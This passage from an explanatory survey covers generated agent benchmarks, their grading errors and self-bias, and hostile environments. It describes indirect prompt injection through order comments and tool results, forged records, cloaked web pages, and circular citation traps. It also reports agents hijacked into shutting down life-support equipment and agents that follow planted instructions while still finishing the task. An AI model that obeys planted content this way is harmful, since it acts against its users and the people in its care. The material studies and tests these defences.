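Dong and colleagues report a reliability of 0.82 for their panel's ratings of environments, measured as an intraclass correlation. This measure is close to 1 when the panel's average ratings reflect differences between the environments and close to 0 when they mostly reflect differences between the raters. A value of 0.82 means that another panel of similar psychologists would probably give similar ratings, although both panels' ratings could be inaccurate.

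Another of their studies is more informative because the reviewers' answers could be checked against known labels. Six psychologists read both reference solutions for 120 tasks, with the labels hidden, and said which value each solution expressed. The majority matched the intended value for 228 of the 240 solutions, or 95%. If the two solutions had been indistinguishable, the psychologists might still have agreed with one another by chance or shared bias, but they could not have matched the labels so often. A similar test for the shop would be to plant a few faults in its tasks and count how many the reviewers find. That would measure the share of faults they miss, which none of the three reviews did.

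### A 5% grading error and the gap between two models

Even when a grader is right 95% of the time, its error rate is often about as large as the difference between two models. Without any attack, GPT-4.1 scored 78.6% on ToolHazard-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.8%. That 4.2-point gap amounts to fewer than four of the 87 tasks.

The effect of grading errors depends on whether they affect both models equally. Let $s$ be a model's true success rate, $f$ the share of successes that the grader rejects and $g$ the share of failures that it accepts. The measured score is

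$$s' = s(1-f) + (1-s)g.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are each 5% for both models, the measured gap is 90% of the true one. A true gap of 4.7 points would be measured as 4.2, and the better model would still score higher on average.

But suppose both models truly succeed 82.8% of the time, and the grader rejects 5% of GPT-4.1's successes and none of Gemini's, perhaps because GPT-4.1 writes dates in a format the grader doesn't recognise. GPT-4.1 would then score 78.7%, almost exactly its actual result. Nothing suggests that this happened in ToolHazard-Bench, but a 5% error rate would be large enough to produce the whole gap.

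Chance could also produce the 4.2-point difference between the two models. If each task were simply passed or failed and the models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points. Partial credit and using the same tasks for both models should narrow the margin, but probably not enough to make the difference reliable. Someone choosing between these models should look at the tasks on which they differ, which are few enough to check by hand.

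### Faults in benchmarks that people built

A 4.5% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make similar mistakes, so the table compares the three reviews with the audits of human-built benchmarks described earlier.

| Benchmark | Tasks written by | Who looked for faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHazard-Bench | Models | Students, before release | 5 of 92 tasks removed |
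| Agent-ValueBench | Models | Psychologists, before release | 29% of tasks changed or removed |
| POSEIDON | Models, from human code | Researchers, after automatic checks | 27 of 600 failed or unverified |
| SWE-bench Verified | People | OpenAI, after release | About 82 of 500 with serious faults |
| SWE-Bench Pro | People | OpenAI, after release | About 30% broken |
| ScienceAgentBench | People | A model, after release | 12 confirmed defects in 102 tasks |

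Human-built customer service benchmarks have problems too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that crashed at the start would get the same credit as one that read the policy and refused. Prime Intellect's rule that a grader must return 0 on the untouched database would prevent this, but it would also exclude every task where the agent should refuse.

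Other benchmarks have done better. When Zhang and colleagues prepared BioCoder, a set of problems drawn from real bioinformatics code, for testing their models, they found that the reference solutions for three of its 157 Python problems (about 2%) wouldn't run in any configuration they tried.

In the table, faults are not obviously more common in generated tasks than in tasks that people wrote. This does not show that models write better tasks, because the audited tasks were selected differently. OpenAI audited the problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model struggled with, which are more likely to be broken, while POSEIDON's reviewers examined a sample spread over all levels of difficulty. A stronger conclusion would require a comparable audit of generated environments, starting with those that strong models keep failing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, failed 59% of a sample from POSEIDON's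 hardest level, and some of those tasks may be broken.

### ClawEnvKit's comparison with human-written tasks

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that ClawEnvKit's environments match or exceed human-written ones in quality. They base this on a comparison of Claw-Eval's 104 tasks with 104 generated ones on three measures.

| Measure | Claw-Eval (people) | ClawEnvKit (model) | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
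| Validity | 100% | 100% | Structural checks |
| Coherence, from 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | Language model |
| Clarity, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.52 | Language model |

Li and colleagues scored the generated tasks using only measures that a computer could calculate, without human ratings. They don't name the model that judged coherence and clarity. A language model also wrote the tasks, so the judge may prefer them because it prefers text that models produce.

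Coherence means that the tools supply what the task requires and that the grader measures what the task asks for. The judge could read ClawEnvKit's scoring rules, which are in the task file, but not Claw-Eval's, which are in separate code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the difference in coherence scores. ClawEnvKit's remaining advantage is 0.14 points for clarity on a five-point scale. Its coherence score of 0.59 is not high, even though the judge could see everything.

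In another check, Li and colleagues inspected all 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, to see whether the grader had rejected a good solution. They found no such case and attributed 43 of the failures to agents using the wrong parameter name. This is useful evidence that the grader isn't too strict with agents that make many tool calls. The check didn't cover agents that found a short solution, or runs that passed when they should have failed, such as one with a double refund. Unclear tool descriptions could also have caused some of the 43 failures, and having a person attempt those tasks would help show whether they did.

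### What item-by-item review misses

A set of tasks can be misleading even if every task in it is sound, since the tasks may all be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Alexander Gill, Abhilasha Ravichander and Ana Marasović had language models write new versions of two human-written reading comprehension test sets. The new questions were often valid by the original guidelines, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones. A reviewer who checked only whether each question was valid would have missed this difference.

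Agent environments show signs of the same problem. AutoGym reports that most tasks made with Agent World Model's method were easy for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 41% of the sample from POSEIDON's hardest level, compared with 24.6% of the main problems in SciCode, a coding benchmark written by scientists. But it solved 70.8% of BioCoder, so generated tasks are not always easier than human-made ones. ClawEnvKit's tasks are meant to take at most 20 rounds of tool calls, which rules out work that lasts for hours.

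A ranking of models can also look wrong even when each task looks fine. On ClawEnvKit's full set, GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 54.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.4%. Opus completed slightly more of the work but scored 0 on more tasks for breaking safety rules. The result may be fair, or some of the safety rules may forbid reasonable actions, so the ranking is a reason to check them.

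Li and colleagues say that scores on the full set of 1,040 tasks and the small set of 104 differ by less than 2% for every model, but their own results contradict this.

| Model | Full set | Small set |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.4% | 44.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 51.4% |

The newer model leads by about six points on one set and trails by more than six on the other, although both came from the same generator. Most of the other models' scores changed by less than two points between the sets, so the small set is good enough for a rough comparison but not for choosing between these two.

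The hardest problem to detect by reading tasks is a bias towards the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of several less common languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English, and each model graded the translations of its own texts. Let $\theta_{M,N}$ be model $M$'s average rank on the test made by model $N$, where 1 is best. The self-bias of $M$ is

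$$\text{bias}_M = \theta_{M,M} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{N \neq M} \theta_{M,N},$$

so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test than on the other two. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, which gives a self-bias of −0.55. Each of the three models came first on the test it had made.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an independent program as the grader, so any remaining bias had to come from the texts.

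| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes and grades the test | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Most of the bias came from grading for Claude, but for GPT-4.1 most of it was present even with the independent grader. Replacing a model judge with code, as many environment generators do, would therefore reduce bias much more in some models' tests than in others.

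Part of the cause is that each model writes in a recognisable style and handles text in that style better than its rivals do. For example, about 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. A reviewer might well object to the repetition, but couldn't tell from reading the texts that they favour Gemini.

*Silencer* (2025), another study of generated benchmarks, reports a different distortion, in which some models score too low on model-written tests, whichever model wrote them. Comparing a model's score on its own test with its scores on other models' tests would not reveal this, since all of the scores would be too low. Detecting it requires a comparison with scores on a human-written test.

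It is unclear how far these results apply to agents. Xu and colleagues found the bias in translation and in answers to ordinary chat prompts, neither of which involves tools or a database. They also suggest that the bias is smaller in languages that models know well, so it may be smaller in agent environments, most of which are in English. ClawEnvKit offers slight evidence against a strong effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its tasks and Claude Haiku judged part of each score, yet GPT-5.4 came first with 58.8%, about five points ahead of Sonnet. Any bias towards Claude was too small to put a Claude model first, though it could have narrowed the gap.

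Xu and colleagues reduced the bias somewhat by keeping only the more varied texts, though the effect differed between models. They also found that a strong model's test remains reliable for comparing much weaker models, because the differences in quality are larger than the bias. To compare models of similar quality, the shop's owner could have two or three model families write tasks from the same policy and check whether each family does best on its own tasks.

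## Environments that mislead or destabilise an agent

The faults described so far were accidents. A *hostile environment* is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the agent fail or serve another goal. For example, a customer of the online shop might forge a delivery record so that the agent refunds an order that arrived months ago.

### Telling sabotage from bad luck

Agents often fail without any attacker. The task may be hard, like AutoGym's question about supplier deliveries, where all the information is available but takes work to find. The environment may be faulty. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that rates merchants' websites on how well agents can use them, describes a resort whose page lists a nightly rate but has no information about tax. An agent with a fixed budget can read the whole page and still not know whether it can afford the stay. The environment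 may also have changed for a benign reason, as when a software update moves a folder.

An agent can make a false statement without having been attacked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a tool failure honestly when they learned of it. They made up values mainly when nothing in their input stated the failure and they had to infer it.

The same change to an agent's environment can be a test or a hostile act. Singh and colleagues use a read-only /workspace directory as an example of a test. A disgruntled employee could make the same change on a company's server the night before an agent prepares the accounts, and the agent would get the same error message.

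The third case is a shop page that shows the true price to people and a false one to shopping agents. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues from Google DeepMind, describes websites that detect a visiting agent and send it a page that looks normal but has different content. A seller could use this technique to change the price that agents see.

The table compares these cases with innocent versions of the same changes.

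| Change | What its maker wants | Has the agent's operator agreed? | Can the agent still finish? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only directory, in a test | To see whether the agent adapts | Yes | Yes, as a trial run confirms | Harmless |
| Read-only directory, set by an administrator | To protect old records | Not asked | Perhaps | Harmless |
| Read-only directory, set by a saboteur | To delay the accounts | No | Perhaps not | Hostile |
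| Wrong price, typed by mistake | Nothing | No | Perhaps | Faulty |
| Wrong price, aimed at agents | A sale the user would refuse | No | Perhaps only by not buying | Hostile |

Whether an environment is hostile depends on intent and consent, which can't be judged from the altered files alone because they can be the same in all three directory cases. The administrator may inconvenience the agent as much as the saboteur does, but doesn't want it to fail. A security tester hired by the shop's owner, like the saboteur, tries to make the agent fail, but has the owner's consent. Researchers who study hostile environments are in the tester's position, since they attack agents that they run themselves.

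How to interpret an agent's failure depends on whether the task could be solved. If a solution exists, as in a hard task or one of AGNI's altered tasks, the agent could have done better. If a saboteur or a bug has removed every solution, the best the agent can do is stop and report the problem. Attackers don't always want to make a task impossible, since a seller who lists a false price, for example, needs the agent to complete the purchase.

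Agents' behaviour in deceptive shops is hard to grade when a task has no clear safe solution. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tests agents on "price drift", where the total at checkout doesn't quite match the prices of the items. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) uses WebDecept, a benchmark of 45 shopping tasks that each come in seven deceptive versions. In two of these versions, the price changes or a link redirects the agent, and WebDecept doesn't specify a safe way to finish the task. An agent that abandons the purchase may have protected its user, but a grader that looks for a completed order would fail it. The paper therefore also gives results without those two versions, which leaves 225 of the 315 combinations of task and deception.

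A shop can also steer an agent without stating anything false. In the shops of *CAVEAT* (2026), every price and product detail is correct, and the agent can find all of them before it buys. The shops influence the agent only through order, prominence and timing, for example by revealing charges one at a time. Regulators restrict some of these practices because true statements can still create a false impression. If a seller uses such practices to make agents buy something the user didn't ask for, the shop fits the definition of a hostile environment. But shops have long put profitable goods in prominent places, so the difference between an ordinary shop and a hostile one is a matter of degree.

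### Instructions, false content and structure

One of the three main ways a hostile environment can work is indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a comment on an order could tell a shop's agent to send the refund to a different card.

An attacker can also plant false content that contains no instructions, such as a forged delivery record. The agent reads the record, applies the refund policy correctly and pays out money it shouldn't. A *misleading environment* is one that works by making the agent accept something false.

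Finally, an attacker can use the environment's structure to disrupt an agent. Suppose the refund policy refers the agent to a page on damaged goods, which refers it to a page on exceptions, which refers it back to the refund policy. Every statement on these pages might be true, but an agent that follows the links will use up its tool calls without refunding anyone. This is a *destabilising environment*, which disrupts the agent's course of action whatever the agent believes.

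Defences against planted instructions may not protect an agent from environments that mislead or destabilise it. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago et al., 2026) gives the example of a security agent that investigates a break-in and finds a forged log entry that marks the problem as already fixed. The agent may then close the investigation. A filter that searches for commands would miss the entry because it contains none.

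Franklin and colleagues instead sort attacks into six categories by the part of the agent's work they target. These categories overlap with the three ways attacks work.

| Category | Target | Main way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Instructions that people can't see, for example in a page's code |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | False or slanted content |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False content in the agent's memory or reference documents |
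| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit instructions |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Signals that make many agents fail together |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person in charge | Agent output that misleads its overseer |

None of the scheme's six categories is defined by loops or dead ends. The closest match is a trap that makes an agent start other agents, which could waste computing power, but its main purpose is to give an attacker control. The scheme therefore makes destabilising environments easy to overlook.

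The categories also differ in how much evidence supports them. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, hidden instructions on web pages changed a model's summary in 15% to 29% of cases. In another, planted instructions partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal much less often. A high success rate for one of these attacks may therefore measure only how often it began to divert the agent.

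Franklin and colleagues call the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories more theoretical. Yet Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. The paper's wording is safer, since demonstrating one small attack doesn't show that a whole category works in practice. The Decoder also notes that many of the categories lacked standard benchmarks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has since introduced new tests for four of the six categories and matched the other two to existing tests.

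### POTEMKIN: false passages and circular references

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested false content and structural traps on the same agents. Their software, POTEMKIN, is a proxy, meaning that it sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, POTEMKIN alters the reply before passing it on. It doesn't change the agent's instructions or model. In the shop, it would edit every answer from the database before the agent reads it.

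The attacker in this experiment is fairly powerful because the agent has no independent source to check against. Zhan and colleagues consider such an attack most feasible where agents choose tools made by strangers or read documents that anyone can contribute. It is less feasible in a closed system with a few trusted tools.

Zhan and colleagues ran about 11,000 trials on five agents: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. All five models date from 2024, so they are far behind current ones. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to write the false passages and fake papers so that no agent would recognise writing from its own model family.

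In the test of false content, an agent had to decide whether a claim was true after a search that returned ten passages. One, three or five of the ten were false. The main measure is the *drift rate*, the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong:

$$\text{DR} = \Pr(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot).$$

Here $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the correct one and $\bot$ means the agent declined to give a verdict. If an agent declines in 20 of 100 runs and gets 40 of the other 80 wrong, its drift rate is 50%.

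Without an attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false, 55.8% when three were, and 57.9% when five were. An attacker can therefore get most of the effect by planting a single passage, and planting five adds little over planting three.

The drift rate also varied with the style of the false passages. It was 54.8% for passages in the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for informal rumours. A forged delivery record in the shop would presumably look neutral as well.

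Zhan and colleagues also report that agents reject true claims about twice as often when the wording is cautious, such as "results suggest" instead of "results prove" (14.5% against 6.8%). This is too little evidence for a general rule, because the percentages imply only about ten errors against five across all the agents, and the increase came entirely from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In the structural test, agents wrote literature reviews using a copy of a real citation network with 9,878 papers. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers whose references led to other fake papers and then back to the start. The *entry rate* is the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one fake paper. The table shows both measures as percentages. The last column counts only runs in which the agent opened a paper and followed a reference.

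| Agent | Wrong verdicts, no attack | Drift rate, half the passages false | Entry rate | Entry rate when following references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 58.0 | 94.6 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 | 55.3 | 5.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8 | 76.2 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 66.2 | 74.7 | 95.6 |

Llama 3 appears very safe in the fourth column only because it hardly did the task, which also makes it little use for writing literature reviews. It opened a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8.

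The entry rate is a poor measure of how badly an agent gets stuck. Zhan and colleagues describe agents collapsing into infinite loops, but the agent returned to fake papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. In another 30.6%, it went round the loop once and then stopped, and in 27.0% it used the fake papers without going round. When agents entered the trap, they made about four retrievals on average, two of them of fake papers. The experiment clearly shows that agents open and trust fake papers, but it provides weaker evidence that circular references destabilise them.

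This also blurs the distinction between the two attacks, because an agent that cites a fake survey has accepted something false. Even so, Zhan and colleagues found that resistance to one attack doesn't predict resistance to the other. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which runs would fail under one attack, then applied it to the other. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a failed run above a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.55 and 0.58.

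The paper also suggests in places that resisting one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other, but the table doesn't support this. Qwen2.5 was the most vulnerable to both, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least vulnerable to both if Llama 3 is left out. Five agents are too few to establish a pattern in either direction. The practical advice still holds, because an owner who has tested an agent only on false passages doesn't know how it will handle a maze of links.

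### AgentLSD: decoys in security challenges

Golinelli and colleagues measured how much a hostile environment hinders an agent that can already do the task. They built 11 new capture-the-flag challenges, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable website and find a secret string, the flag. Six models made five attempts at each challenge and captured the flag in 136 of 330 attempts (41%).

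They then altered the challenges by adding one of 14 traps to the web pages, such as a fake success message or a pointer to an administrator page that leads nowhere. The weakness in the website, the way to exploit it and the check on the flag all stayed the same, so a difference in results between an altered challenge and its original can be attributed to the trap. Three models faced all 14 traps, while GPT-5 faced only five because of cost. The reported results cover the five challenges that models solved most often.

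The most consistent effect was extra effort. Successful runs without interference usually took 10 to 30 turns, and agents that still captured the flag despite interference typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. In one challenge, a fake confirmation page added 39 turns to a task that had taken Gemma-4 31B about 10. Gemma still succeeded in all five attempts, so the success rate alone would not have shown the effect.

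The effect on success varied much more. Gemma's success barely fell, DeepSeek-V4 Flash captured fewer flags, and GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its successes under the worst types of trap, which redirected the agent to a false goal or tempted it to explore a decoy. GPT-5 also captured fewer flags, but it was tested on the traps that had harmed the other models most.

Golinelli and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more robust, but their results without traps don't quite fit that conclusion. Without traps, DeepSeek captured 24 of 25 flags on the five challenges and Gemma captured 22, yet Gemma resisted the traps better.

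Records of which pages the agents visited suggest another explanation.

| Model | Runs in which it visited a decoy | Success after visiting | Success without visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but did just as well when it visited them as when it didn't. GPT-OSS visited them less often but spent a median of about 14 steps there, compared with about four for the other two models. How quickly an agent gives up on a decoy seems to matter more than whether it visits one, which is another reason to be cautious about POTEMKIN's entry rates. The comparison doesn't prove that the decoys caused the failures, because an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to try them.

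The experiment lacks an important control, pages with harmless text of the same length as the traps, so some of the extra effort could come from having more to read. Golinelli and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the traps are short. They also ran no significance tests and had only five attempts per combination.

### EnvTrap: robots in rearranged rooms

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) included that kind of control in a study of robots. The attacker can move objects around a room but can't add any, change the robot's instructions or interfere with its cameras. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can normally pick up a book without trouble, but if the attacker has balanced something heavy on the book, picking it up makes the heavy object fall.

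Each test has three versions. The usual action works in the safe scene but causes an accident in the trap scene. In the third scene, which Liu and colleagues call a null-trap, the attacker has moved the same objects to positions as unusual as those in the trap scene, but the action is harmless. For example, the heavy object might stand beside the book. If robots fail in both rearranged scenes, the unfamiliar layout could be the cause, but if they fail only in the trap scene, the cause is the dangerous relation between the objects.

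Liu and colleagues built 143 scene templates and checked each set of scenes in three ways. The trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing. The usual action had to cause the accident in the trap scene but not in the other two. Five volunteers had to agree that the layout was plausible.

In simulation, five robot control models caused accidents in 83.4% of trap scenes on average, and in no more than 1.4% of null-trap scenes. The models succeeded in 81% to 96% of safe scenes, so the accidents weren't due to misunderstanding the task. In most pairs of safe and trap scenes, they performed the same actions in both. Three of the models also controlled real robots, and caused accidents in 82.4% of 420 attempts in trap scenes and in 1.2% of attempts in null-trap scenes.

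Ten volunteers judged from pictures of 30 scenes whether the proposed action was safe, and they were right 95.7% of the time. They knew they were looking for hazards, however, so comparing them with the robots isn't fair. A better comparison is a vision-language model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict accidents and block dangerous actions. In simulation, it cut the accident rate from 83.4% to about 7%, while success in safe scenes fell by about five percentage points. The robots' cameras therefore captured the information needed to avoid most accidents.

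Two features of the study weaken the claim that moving objects is enough to cause these accidents. Some of the seven accident types, such as gripping a bottle too lightly or carrying a cup too fast, seem to depend at least as much on how the robot moves as on where the objects are. Also, Liu and colleagues require the task to remain feasible, but none of the three checks runs a safe solution in the trap scene. They measured task success only in safe scenes, so a low accident rate in a trap scene could come from a robot that does nothing.

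EnvTrap also doesn't fit neatly into either type of hostile environment. The cameras show the room as it is, so the robot receives no false information, and it carries out its plan without interruption. The attack resembles AGNI's changes, except that the attacker's intent makes it hostile.

### What newer models change

Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the POTEMKIN experiment on five newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. When half of the passages were false, these models got an average of 42.5% of verdicts wrong (the drift rate), compared with 58.4% for the original five.

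The newer models entered 72.7% of traps on average, the same as the four older models that regularly used their tools. But they wasted less effort once inside, with fake papers making up 36% of the papers they visited, compared with about 54% for those four older models in the same test. The difference was clearest for Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered 58% of traps, more than twice the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fake papers made up only 19% of its visits, down from 53%. The newer Claude model may enter more traps because it does more research, and then leave them sooner.

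False tool results also mislead agents in tasks other than citation and fact-checking. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with false results from a web search, a program that runs code, and a second model acting as an assistant. On average, the agents adopted the false result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0% of the time with web search. They often did so even on questions they answered correctly without the tool. In some cases, an agent adopted the false result after questioning it in its reasoning and even stating the correct answer there. When prompted to verify results, agents adopted false ones less often with all three tools.

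An October 2026 experiment, *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, used much more recent models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents had to keep the people in a simulated habitat alive, and the attack was meant to make the agents shut down vital equipment. In most of the runs that ended in a shutdown, the text the agent read beforehand did not mention any equipment or contain any request for a change. The agent worked out the harmful action for itself, so a filter for suspicious requests would not have detected the attack.

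These shutdowns are hard to interpret because the planted text invited the agent to show that it recognised a test. In one run, Grok 4.6 chose the harmful action as the demonstration the test called for. It might have acted differently if it had believed the people were real. In another run, GPT-6 Astra read only the first part of the planted text and acknowledged the assignment in it, but said the assignment did not override its duty to keep people alive.

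## Generators built to produce hostile environments

Researchers built most of the hostile environments described so far by hand or by altering an existing environment. A generator could write the environment and the attack together, but ordinary generators don't. In *Agent World Model* (Wang et al., 2026), agents meet only accidental faults, which cause errors in about 4% of training runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deliberate changes such as corrupted records or malicious tool results. ToolHazard, which Mou and colleagues presented in August 2026, adds an automated attacker to an ordinary generator.

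### ToolHazard's three modules

The *environment simulator* works much like EnvScaler. It starts from the same two task collections and uses the same kind of testing by a pair of models. It produced 191 environments, 140 for training and 51 for testing. Song and colleagues report the same total for EnvScaler, divided into groups of the same sizes, so the two projects may well share their environments, although Mou and colleagues present theirs as the simulator's own output.

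The *user simulator* fills the database and writes long tasks that fit the data. For the online shop, it might add the order for the broken blender and write a task that requires the agent to check the policy, refund the customer and update the stock.

The *attacker agent* looks for places where outside text can reach the target agent, such as the comment field on an order. It observes a normal run to see which of them the target agent reads, then writes a competing goal and stores it in one of those places. In the shop, the goal might be to change another customer's address. The attacker can alter only stored content, not the user's request, the tools or the target agent's instructions. A model also writes checks on the final database to test whether the attacker's goal was achieved, just as it does for the user's task.

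More than half of the environments were unsuitable because they had no field that an outsider could fill in and the agent would read during its task. That left 60 of the 140 training environments and 28 of the 51 test environments. The 28 test environments contain 512 tools and, after the human review described earlier, 87 tasks. These tasks take about 16 steps on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built by hand in 2024. ToolHazard attacks each task in six ways, which differ in how they present the competing goal to the agent.

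### How often the attacks worked

Mou and colleagues tested seven models. They define the attack success rate as the average share of the attacker's checks that pass, so a rate of 50% could mean that half of the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them succeeded halfway. They measure completion of the user's task the same way. The table gives percentages, and the averages cover the six types of attack.

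| Model | User's task completed, average | Attack success, weakest type | Attack success, strongest type | Attack success, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 1.2 | 59.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 1.2 | 75.6 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.2 | 3.5 | 63.2 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1 | 4.7 | 65.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0 | 1.2 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 11.8 | 54.3 | 36.5 |
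| Qwen3-4B | 38.1 | 3.7 | 43.2 | 26.8 |

The same type of attack was the weakest against all seven models. AgentDojo and other benchmarks already used this older type, so developers have had time to train against it. It succeeded 1.18% of the time against each of GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which is what one success in 85 attempts would give. The same attack may have succeeded against all three, perhaps because its checks pass whatever the agent does.

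The most effective type of attack varied between models. One type succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 63.2% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks better on average. The same type also worked nearly twice as well on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A benchmark that used only this type would rank these models in the wrong order.

An attack can also disrupt the user's task. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of its tasks without an attack but 41.3% under one of the six attack types. Mou and colleagues conclude that attacks consistently reduce agents' task performance, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's declined little. Its lowest score under attack was less than three points below its normal 82.8%, a difference of two or three tasks.

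Attacks worked better when tools returned free text than when they returned structured data such as JSON. Mou and colleagues suggest that labelled fields help a model distinguish data from instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern on web pages, where models followed planted instructions more often when they received the page as plain text.

These rates don't estimate the risk to a shop that already uses an agent. ToolHazard keeps only the environments where the attacker's text will reach the agent, while a real agent might handle thousands of orders without encountering an attack. Mou and colleagues describe the system as a stress test in generated settings, not a direct estimate of risk in production. The subjects also come from only two task collections, and the tests leave out agents that work through a browser.

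### Why a weak agent can look safe

Attacks had the lowest average success against Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, which Mou and colleagues attribute to its poor ability to follow instructions. To carry out the attacker's goal, an agent has to find the right record and call the right tool with the right arguments, as it does for any other task. Qwen3-4B completes only 38% of the user's work, so it will probably fail at much of the attacker's work too.

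Dividing each model's average attack success by its average task completion roughly allows for this. The ratio is 0.70 for Qwen3-4B, about the same as for GPT-4.1 (0.72) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.68), and nearly twice that for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.38). These ratios aren't precise, because the attackers' goals may be easier than the users' tasks, but they give no reason to think that Qwen3-4B recognises attacks better than the larger models do.

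In other benchmarks too, a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 3.2% of the time, but this was because a spending limit cut its runs short. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that many models with low rates had failed to produce a usable answer. It also found that some models warned the user about a planted instruction and then followed it anyway, so a warning isn't proof of safety either.

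Mou and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more susceptible. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the most user tasks and was the easiest to hijack, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed almost as many and had the second-lowest average attack success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. *INFUSE* reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, so neither age nor size predicts the order well. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of its job and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only that the task was done would rarely notice anything wrong.

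### Training on generated attacks

People can't write enough attacks by hand to train a model to resist them, so developers commonly have another model find them, as *PIPETTE* (2026) explains. Mou and colleagues tested whether ToolHazard's attacks are useful for this. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B first to imitate successful runs in clean environments, and then by reinforcement learning in environments that contained attacks. The reward for a run $\tau$ was

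$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - R_{\text{injected}}(\tau),$$

where the first term measures completion of the user's task and the second measures completion of the attacker's goal. If the shop's agent refunds the blender and ignores the planted comment, it earns 1. If it refunds the blender and also changes the other customer's address, it earns 0. Doing nothing earns 0 as well, so the agent can't get the full reward by refusing to work.

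Training in any environment changes how well an agent works, which could change how it responds to attacks. To control for this, Mou and colleagues trained a second copy of each model in clean environments only. The table shows the rates of task completion and attack success, as percentages, on AgentDojo, which they did not help build, and on ToolHazard's own test set.

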